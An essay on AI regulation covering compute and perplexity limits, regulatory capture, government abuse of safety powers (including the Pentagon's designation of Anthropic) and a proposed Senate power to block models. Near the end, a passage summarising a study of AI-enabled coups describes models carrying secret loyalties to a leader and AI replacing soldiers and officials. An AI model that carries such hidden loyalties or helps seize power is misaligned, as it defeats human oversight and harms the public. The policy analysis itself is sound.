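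OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting AI development using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but prefer other limits, partly because companies could cheat. For example, a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure misses improvements made after pretraining.

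Every such measure will cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. A ban can miss fewer dangerous systems if it covers more harmless ones. The draft treaty treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and in an emergency its director-general can tighten those limits immediately for 30 days. It allows exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. These rules make evasion harder, but they also give officials wide discretion, and companies that want an exception will lobby for one.

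### The gain-of-function moratorium

The United States has paused dangerous research before. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health, which funded them, later exempted ten. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

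Officials used the pause to commission a long study of the risks and benefits, and an advisory board proposed the principles behind the new review. But the review examined only a handful of projects, and critics complained that its definition left too much to the judgement of the agencies that fund the research. The condition for ending a pause, in this case a new policy, can be met without anyone showing that the research has become safer.

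The moratorium also covered only federal money, so private and foreign laboratories could continue. One American grant paid for work on bat coronaviruses, partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 the NIH decided that the planned experiments fell outside the pause, as long as the researchers stopped and reported any engineered virus that grew much better than the original. The NIH said in 2021 that one such virus had made mice sicker and that the grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, had failed to report it promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. (According to the NIH, the viruses in those experiments were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.)

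This record shows the danger of exemptions and vague definitions. It is less informative about whether governments could monitor a halt to large training runs, because a frontier developer needs a building full of chips and enough electricity for a town, while a virologist can do dangerous work in an ordinary-looking laboratory. The record is more relevant to the treaty's ban on AI research. A better training method may need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and officials would have to decide in advance which ideas were likely to be dangerous, as the NIH did with viruses.

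## Capture by the companies being regulated

Companies have a reason to influence the officials who decide which systems a law covers or who gets an exemption. If the companies succeed at the public's expense, the result is regulatory capture.

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gave the classic explanation of regulatory capture. As Carvão, Adler and colleagues summarise it in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a few companies with a lot at stake have stronger reasons to influence a rule than millions of consumers who each have little at stake. Suppose a rule takes $1 a year from each of 340 million Americans and divides it equally among five companies. Each company gains $68 million a year and can easily pay lobbyists to defend the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an evening opposing it to save $1. Companies can influence officials without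 bribing them, because officials may rely on the industry's experts or hope to work in the industry later.

Stigler thought capture was normal, and that industries usually "acquired" their regulation. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline into the American market since 1938. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

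Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought people diagnosed capture too readily. Their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) sets a stricter test that requires evidence of three things.

1. Some other policy would have served the public better.
2. The actual policy moved away from it, toward what the industry wanted.
3. The industry meant to move the policy, and its actions did so.

An industry's approval of a rule therefore does not prove capture, a point *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) also takes from Carpenter. Capture also comes in degrees. A captured rule may still be better than none, or it may be so bad that the public would gain from its repeal.

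### Weaker rules or higher barriers

Companies can capture regulation by weakening the rules that apply to them, or by supporting demanding rules that keep out smaller rivals and open models, whose weights anyone can download.

| | Weaker rules | Higher barriers |
|---|---|---|
| What the company wants | Fewer duties for itself | Duties that its rivals cannot meet |
| Who loses | People exposed to the danger | Smaller companies, open-model developers and their customers |
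| Evidence for it | Legislators dropped a useful duty because the company lobbied against it | The company lobbied to cover rivals without a good safety reason |
| Evidence against it | The company accepts costly duties that it could have avoided | The company asks for its rivals to be exempt |

Critics often confuse evidence that a company wants weaker rules with evidence that it wants rules that keep out competitors. When Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, many people suspected that OpenAI wanted to shut out competitors. In Europe, according to *reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI lobbied to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" class, which carries strict legal duties. That lobbying is good evidence that OpenAI wanted weaker rules in Europe, but not that it wanted American licences to keep out competitors.

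In October 2026, a bill drafted by Anthropic drew two complaints within days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Both complaints could be right, since a bill can cover too many companies and require too little of each. To support them, Sacks would have to show what the bill would cost startups, and the safety advocates would have to show which powers officials would lose.

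Most of the experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* were concerned that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted the 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those were sceptical. One thought developers were not yet seeking barriers to entry because they had not managed to commercialise their products. The other said that the worry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of training already keeps small companies out.

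The study records expert opinion at a time when the United States had hardly any rules to capture, and most interviewees did not think capture had already happened. The remark about commercialisation is also out of date, since Anthropic now takes in billions of dollars a month and has a market to protect. The interviews also show why the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is difficult to apply to AI. Preventing harm came up as a goal of regulation in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the experts named 14 goals in all, and some of these conflict, so someone who cares most about innovation may see a weakened rule as an improvement.

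### Lobbying and elections

Wei and colleagues also asked how companies influence policy. The table shows how many of the 17 interviews identified each channel as important.

| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, including which dangers and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through universities | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
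| Officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Swamping officials with information | 1 |

Companies have since spent much more on lobbying and elections. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying and OpenAI $1.2 million, both records (The Next Web, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). Anthropic's lobbyists worked on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending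 amid AI policy fights*, 2026).

Anthropic's quarterly lobbying total is about 15 minutes of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Lobbying is cheap compared with what companies could gain from a favourable definition, so small sums are not reassuring. But the totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for, and Anthropic could have spent the same amount arguing for stricter rules or weaker ones.

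In the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns) spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets significant support from Anthropic.

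Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

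These defeats are weak evidence that the industry has little influence. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and that the largest network was mostly backing candidates in safe seats. A donor who supports a near-certain winner can do little to change the result, but may get a more sympathetic hearing afterwards. Other politicians may also have noticed that sponsoring an AI safety law can attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. If so, some bills would never be introduced, and those are very hard to count.

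### Expertise, staff and information

Legislators depend on AI companies because few other people know how frontier models work. A 2023 Stanford HAI brief called this "a dangerous dynamic", since the companies that know most about the risks also have a stake in how Congress deals with them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. The staffer compared it to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

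Expertise also gives companies early influence over what regulation looks like. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, in 2023, and some experts worried that such documents would set the agenda for lawmakers. Two years later, California's SB 53 required large developers to write safety frameworks. Whether this was capture depends on what California would otherwise have done. A legislature serves the public when it copies a good practice from industry, but may not if it does so because nobody involved can suggest anything stricter.

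People who move between government and AI companies bring their knowledge and loyalties with them. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. In California, a leader of the group that devised "trust but verify" has joined Anthropic.

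People who move between industry and government don't all push policy in the same direction. Christiano once ran alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the federal AI Safety Institute in 2024, and now wants a pause. Sacks went from venture capital to the White House and opposes an approval system. Refusing to hire anyone from the industry would leave regulators with even fewer experts, so waiting periods before officials can lobby their old colleagues are a more practical safeguard. Wei and colleagues also recommend building expertise in government and civil society with independent funding.

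In one theory of capture, companies swamp regulators with technical material that nobody else can check. Tran and colleagues tested part of this theory using 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. After adjusting for comment length, they found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This fits the 2024 interviews, in which only one expert mentioned swamping.

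The finding doesn't rule out capture, because agencies don't simply follow whoever cites the most papers. Other research discussed by Tran and colleagues found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. Comments also cannot show what companies leave out, which was the more common worry in the interviews. Regulators cannot write rules to prevent a repeat of incidents they never hear about. For example, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI refused to give California details of all its loss-of-control incidents.

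### Licences, small firms and open models

In the fourth story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, Congress bans models trained with more than a certain amount of computation unless the developer has a licence. No useful open model can meet the requirements, so customers have to rent AI from a few large companies, whose profits double. Three of these companies come to make more than half of everything that Americans manufacture, and they seem to dictate policy to the government. Independent researchers also lose the open models they used to study how to understand and steer AI.

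The capture story depends on a licence that open models cannot get. Some safety duties would exclude open models even if nobody intended it. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot monitor users or switch the model off, as a company running the model on its own computers can. But it can still test the model before release, though perhaps not cheaply. Legislators who want to keep open models legal can therefore favour duties that developers can complete before release. If they require monitoring afterwards, they should say what danger justifies the loss of open models.

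So far, American legislatures have not passed the kind of AI laws one would expect from regulatory capture. California, New York and Illinois require no licence, and the main duties in their laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The federal FRONTIER Act would also vary its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

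A made-up compliance cost of $10 million a year shows how much difference such an exemption makes.

| Annual revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with a $500 million exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% of revenue | None |
| $400 million | 2.5% | None |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $68 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

The exemption protects the smallest company from a rule that could otherwise ruin it. The largest company still has an advantage over a rival that has just crossed the threshold, but 1.7% of revenue is unlikely to keep a growing company out of the market.

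The exemption lowers barriers but leaves some dangerous models uncovered. Safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Critics can call a law a barrier to small firms if it covers those models, or mis-targeted if it doesn't. Legislators cannot fully avoid both complaints, but they can reduce the conflict by paying for small developers' tests or by requiring tests only when a model has shown a specific dangerous ability.

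### Sacks's charge against Amodei's plan

Amodei's plan of November 2026 would require risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies and limits on the pace of development. Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

1. Assessments and audits have fixed costs, which do not fall in proportion to a company's size.
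2. A large laboratory can absorb these costs, especially if it sells a single family of models.
3. Businesses are building many small, customised models, and the costs would be too high for each of them.

If each assessment cost $1 million, a laboratory with one model family would pay $1 million, while a company with 50 customised models would pay $50 million. The economics is sound, but the argument assumes that the law would cover customised models. Amodei's plan is an outline, so whether they would be covered would depend on the wording of a bill. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only to companies that train a much more capable model, so it would not delay a business adapting a small one.

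Sacks had a better case against Anthropic's leaked bill, which treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a well-run training job, so reaching that threshold would take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The threshold would cover companies far from the frontier unless the bill also exempted them by revenue, and more of them as computing became cheaper.

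Amodei answered the general accusation of regulatory capture in a post on X in August. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, and that SB 53 completely exempts companies below its revenue threshold. That overstates the exemption, because smaller frontier developers still have a few duties. But these duties are light, and few small companies can afford the training runs above 10^26 operations that would make them frontier developers.

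Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had objected to the exemption in SB 1047 because its threshold was lower. If his account is right, this is good evidence that Anthropic was not trying to raise barriers for its rivals, since a company that wanted to burden them would prefer a law that covered more of them. It is not evidence either way about whether Anthropic wants weak rules for itself.

Some supporters of regulation distrust Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A slowdown that held back every company equally would preserve Anthropic's lead, but one that held back only the best models, as Amodei proposed in August, would let rivals catch up. How a bill treated the companies in second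 and third place would therefore be a good test of whom it was meant to help.

Sacks has interests too, since venture capitalists invest in the startups that barriers would hurt. Wei and colleagues warn that companies' accusations of capture are sometimes self-serving. Neither man's interests determine whether his argument is correct. Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than through an approval system, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Liability has lower fixed costs, but it puts less pressure on a company that could not pay for the damage.

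### When a self-serving rule is also right

A rule can benefit the company that asks for it and also serve the public. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals called CFCs, announced its support for international limits on them. It stood to profit from the substitutes it was developing. But CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and the limits that governments agreed in 1987 allowed the layer to start recovering. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this was not capture, because the policy moved toward the public interest.

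The ozone example doesn't show that Amodei is right about AI, because scientists could measure ozone and many of those calling for limits had nothing to sell. Four kinds of evidence would help separate a sound proposal for AI rules from a self-serving one.

- **Independent support.** People with no stake in the company recommend the same provision for the same reason.
- **Private lobbying.** The company asks for the same thing in meetings as in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly supported regulation were much less supportive in private.
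- **Willingness to give up the advantage.** The company still supports the rule after legislators exempt its rivals or make its own duties more expensive.
- **Results.** After the law takes effect, new developers keep entering the market and the danger falls.

Outside audits have fairly strong expert support, since California's expert group and Stanford's researchers both recommended independent scrutiny. Evidence of how companies lobby to shape the rules is harder to get. Legislatures could make it easier to get by requiring companies to publish the amendments they ask for and their spending on lobbying.

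### Whether simple rules are harder to capture

Kokotajlo thought simple rules were the best protection against capture. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Kokotajlo wrote that schemes in which developers test a model for dangers and then add safeguards ran a high risk of capture, and would probably lead to a "selective pause" that spared the large companies that most needed to stop. Kokotajlo left OpenAI partly out of disillusionment about this. Kokotajlo thought a full pause would be "harder to get regulatory-captured than something more nuanced".

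An evaluation scheme requires many decisions, such as which tests to use, what score counts as a pass and which safeguards are good enough. Suppose that the industry has a 10% chance of swaying each decision in its favor, independently, and that one such decision is enough to ruin the scheme. With two decisions, the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%. With 20 decisions, it is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Real schemes are less fragile, because one badly chosen test doesn't make the others useless, but a more complex scheme still gives lobbyists more decisions to influence.

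Making a rule simple does more to stop companies from weakening it than to stop it from shutting out new competitors. "No new airlines" was a simple policy, and it suited the existing airlines well. A pause that let companies go on selling their current models would similarly protect the leading companies from rivals that had not caught up. Companies would also fight a pause much harder than an evaluation scheme, because it would cost them more, and they would seek exemptions, as virologists did during the gain-of-function moratorium. But the public would notice exemptions more easily if the rule were simple.

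Richard Ngo complained in the same discussion that supporters of regulation had not thought much about how capture might make an AI catastrophe more likely. Another commenter replied that nearly everyone they knew in AI policy had considered it, at least well enough to name the obvious ways it could happen. Ngo said this was not enough and wanted papers, talks or at least blog posts. Kokotajlo recalled that in their earlier conversations he had called capture the most likely outcome and had therefore doubted whether the work was helping.

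Researchers, including Wei and colleagues, have written more about capture since then, and *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps the industry's interference in regulation. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared weak rules or none, which would leave the danger roughly where it was, whereas Ngo worried about rules that would increase it. The stories by 1a3orn illustrate how that might happen, but they don't show how often captured safety rules have made an industry more dangerous.

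## Abuse of regulatory power by governments

Officials can also use safety powers for their own ends, such as punishing opponents, rewarding allies or watching critics, without any company having lobbied them. This abuse differs from capture, which benefits the regulated industry, because it benefits officials and their political allies, often while harming a company. It also differs from an honest mistake, in which officials try to prevent a danger but misjudge it.

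A regulator's refusal to let a company release a model can be capture, abuse or error, depending on the reason for it. It is capture if a rival lobbied for the refusal against the evidence, abuse if the real reason was that the company's chief executive had criticised the president, and error if the regulator misread the test results. Officials rarely write down a bad motive, so courts have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether officials treated similar companies alike, followed the usual procedure and went no further than the danger required.

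| Form of abuse | Example |
|---|---|
| Selective approval | In 1972 President Nixon said privately that the Washington Post would have trouble renewing its television licences. Supporters of his then challenged the licences of two of its stations, though the Post kept them |
| Retaliation | The US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a security risk in March 2026 after it refused new contract terms. Courts disagree about whether this was lawful |
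| Demands for access or surveillance | Russia's security service used an anti-terrorism law to demand encryption keys from the messaging company Telegram, and Russia blocked the service in 2018 when it refused |
| Control of what models say | Since August 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment |
| Exemption of the state's own projects | California's SB 53 leaves "lawful activity of the federal government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk |

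China's system is the closest thing to an AI licensing scheme that serves political ends. But China censored newspapers and the internet long before it had chatbots, so the example shows that a government that already wants to control speech will use an approval system to do it, not that approval systems turn other governments into censors.

Exemptions let a government build systems that it considers too dangerous for anyone else, without any of the checks that apply to companies. An exemption is not itself an abuse, though, and California has little power to regulate the federal government anyway.

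### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In the closest American case, Anthropic supplied Claude to the Defense Department on terms that prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. Anthropic refused on February 26.

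The next day Hegseth publicly instructed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its own systems. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that the department used a rarely invoked security law when it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

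Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the department had relied on two different laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the department used | A defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | March 26: the judge suspended the designation | April 8: the court refused to suspend it |
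| Main ruling | August 27: the judge set the designation aside | September 25: the court upheld it by two votes to one |

The Californian judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The majority in Washington took nearly the opposite view. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national-security work that the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

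Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar case for the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer argues that when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system, commanders can't be sure the system will work when they need it.

That is a good reason to stop buying Claude and to keep it out of contractors' work on military systems. It is a weaker reason for an urgent security label, especially as the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months. The department could reply that nobody can replace such software overnight during a war. The evidence about motive is mixed, but the ultimatum and the speed of the response fit retaliation better than a routine security review.

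The case also shows that an appeal may do little to protect a company if it is slow. The 180 days for removing Claude would have run out on September 2, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled. In April, when that court refused to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a conflict.

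On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

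### The order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. A supplier that violates these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay to remove the model. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance that December.

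The order covers only what the government buys, and it says the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. Suppliers can meet part of the neutrality rule by disclosing a model's instructions and tests. Any customer may specify what it wants, so the order is not clearly an abuse. But developers usually train one model for many customers, so a condition on federal sales could change the answers other customers get. "Neutral" is also vague enough that officials could be lenient with a friendly company and strict with a critical one.

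The two cases show that American officials will use the powers they have to pressure a frontier developer, and that a court may let them. They aren't evidence that officials abuse AI safety laws, because the government acted as a customer or used security laws instead. In Anthropic's case, it wanted fewer restrictions on the model.

They also give some idea of what the same officials could do with a licensing power. Anthropic lost military business, but its revenue kept growing because it could sell to everyone else. An official who could block a model's release could stop the company from selling it to anyone.

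### How safety rules could lead to authoritarian rule

Some people who fear AI also fear that the powers needed to control it could help someone set up a dictatorship.

1. Effective control of frontier AI needs strong powers, such as inspecting companies, blocking models and tracking chips.
2. Strong powers attract people who want them for other ends.
3. Advanced AI increases what such people could gain.
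4. Strict regulation could therefore make lasting authoritarian rule more likely.

The first step is true only of some rules. A worldwide ban that lets governments inspect computers and monitor researchers gives officials a great deal of power they could abuse, while a law that makes companies publish their safety frameworks gives them little.

The second step can hold even if today's officials are trustworthy, because a power outlasts the people who first hold it. Suppose each four-year presidential term has a 10% chance of bringing in an administration willing to abuse a power. If the terms are independent, the chance of at least one such administration in five terms is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

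Governments can change how they use a regulatory power, as they have with the American rules for designating financial firms whose collapse could threaten the economy. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the government tightened its approach to designation in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of the change in 2026. Such changes mean that legislators who create a power can't predict how later officials will use it, though a change of policy isn't in itself an abuse.

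*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of the third step. So far, anyone who seizes power has needed many other people to cooperate. The August 1991 coup in Moscow, for example, failed partly because commandos would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need those people's cooperation.

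Davidson and co-authors describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others use. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at weapons development, planning or persuasion.

In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Ngo combined this fear with a second one. Ngo thought the regulation that would satisfy people who put the chance of doom above 80% had a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies. Ngo did not know how large that chance was. The two dangers need different remedies, because a government could be excellent at alignment and use its obedient systems to stay in power forever.

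Tabarrok argues that governments will restrict private AI but keep building their own, because they compete militarily and like tools for policing and propaganda. This argument doesn't assume that anyone plans a coup. The analogy is with nuclear technology, which governments regulated strictly for civilians while they raced to build weapons. On this view, safety rules would slow AI overall, but the most dangerous uses would be slowed less than the rest.

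One weakness of the analogy is that governments developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, while armed forces now buy much of their AI from companies that develop it for commercial customers. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to remove Claude, which suggests how much it had come to depend on one of these companies. A rule that slowed commercial development would therefore slow military AI too, at least until governments could train comparable models themselves.

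People also disagree about whether authoritarian rule would last. One commenter on the essay reported an argument that the Soviet Union, which collapsed with the technology of the 1970s, would have survived with the computers of 2020. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, called this pure speculation, since China still relies on markets and nobody is trying to run a planned economy with modern computers. His reply answers the claim that computers would rescue a failing economy, but not the concern of Davidson and co-authors that a ruler with AI soldiers and police could survive however badly the economy did.

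The risk of abuse depends largely on whether a power lets officials stop AI systems or use them. Refusing a licence does not let an official direct the model, so it would help a would-be dictator only indirectly, for example by leaving a loyal company without rivals. A government that runs the only advanced AI project controls the systems themselves, which is much closer to what someone would need to stage a coup.

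Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal falls between the two. All research on artificial general intelligence would take place in a single United Nations project, where a diverse group of countries could see the work and vote on each major training run. This would put the most capable systems in one place but divide control over them. It would be safer than a national project only if the other members could stop the host country from seizing the facility.

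### Replies to the argument

Governments already have many of these powers and would keep them even if no safety law passed. The Pentagon designated Anthropic without an AI statute, and in June 2026 the administration used export controls to restrict who could use two of the company's models. Trump said in September that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*).

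A safety law should therefore be judged by how much it adds to the existing risk of abuse. If existing powers give a would-be dictator a 3% chance of success and the law raises it to 3.5%, the law adds half a percentage point. A well-written law could even reduce the risk by replacing broad discretion with a narrow standard, but only if Congress also limited the older powers. Legislatures more often add a new power and leave the old ones in place.

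Davidson and co-authors argue that the heads of AI companies might also stage a coup. A chief executive could, for instance, have engineers build a secret loyalty into a model that the armed forces later adopt. Outsiders would be unlikely to discover this unless someone had the right to examine the model. Several of the study's remedies are forms of regulation, including audits for secret loyalties, transparency about capabilities and rules that stop any small group from having exclusive access to the best systems.

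This reply doesn't justify every safety law. Audits and transparency make it harder for both companies and governments to act in secret. A law that shut down all but one developer would have the opposite effect, because a president would need to win over or coerce only one company.

Wei Dai and Kokotajlo also think the right kind of regulation would reduce the risk of totalitarianism. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarian rule, expects artificial general intelligence to increase that risk and supports a pause partly to give people time to deal with it. Legislatures could use that time to decide who may command military AI, and researchers could learn to detect hidden loyalties.

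Another commenter expected the restrictions actually proposed to hold back the public while "centralized powers" continued AI development at a slower pace, much like the selective pause that Kokotajlo feared. To avoid this, a pause would have to bind governments as well as the leading companies. A pause that exempted military projects would also give the state time to get ahead of everyone who might restrain it.

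### A test case: the Senate's blocking power

In September 2026, Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were discussing whether a Senate bill should let the federal government block the release of AI models it considered unsafe, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). This is one of the powers that critics fear most. The bill would apply to the most capable models and stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

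| Question | What the negotiators were considering | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The commerce secretary could demand proof of precautions and send government auditors to test products | Who would order a block, and who would run the safety tests |
| On what standard? | Developers would have a "duty of care" to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm | What counts as reasonable, and how dangerous a model must be before the government can block it |
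| With what appeal? | A company could challenge a block in federal court | How much power the government would have, and whether the block would apply during the case |

The president appoints the commerce secretary and can dismiss them at any time. A secretary who also controlled the tests could order a hard one for a critic and an easy one for a donor. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. This would be some protection if the scientists had to publish their findings before the secretary decided, because a secretary who overruled them would have to explain why.

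The "reasonable" standard is a bigger problem. American courts have applied it to drivers and doctors for generations, but they have hardly any settled practice to compare a frontier developer with. No test can yet establish that a very capable model is aligned, so an official could find a plausible reason to call almost any such model unsafe.

The Anthropic litigation shows how this might work in court. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every leading language model. If unpredictability is enough to justify a restriction, officials can restrict whichever of these companies they choose, and a court will find that they had a reason.

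The value of an appeal depends on what happens while the court is deciding. The appeals court in Washington ruled 206 days after Hegseth's formal determination against Anthropic, even though it had agreed to expedite the case. A company whose model stayed blocked for that long could win its case and still lose most of the model's commercial value. But if the company could sell the model until the court ruled, a dangerous model might be in use for just as long.

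Congress could limit both risks with a short emergency block that lapses unless a judge extends it. Federal courts already issue similar temporary orders, which normally last 14 days when the other side has had no chance to respond. With the same limit, the government would have two weeks to show a judge that the danger was real, and a company that had done nothing wrong would be held up for two weeks.

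*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators had not published the bill's text by mid-September, so the provisions in the table come from aides, lobbyists and other people close to the talks. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz said a committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Trump's remark about existing authorities also suggested that he would not sign a bill setting new rules. Cantwell has since released her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Law360).

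### Legal safeguards

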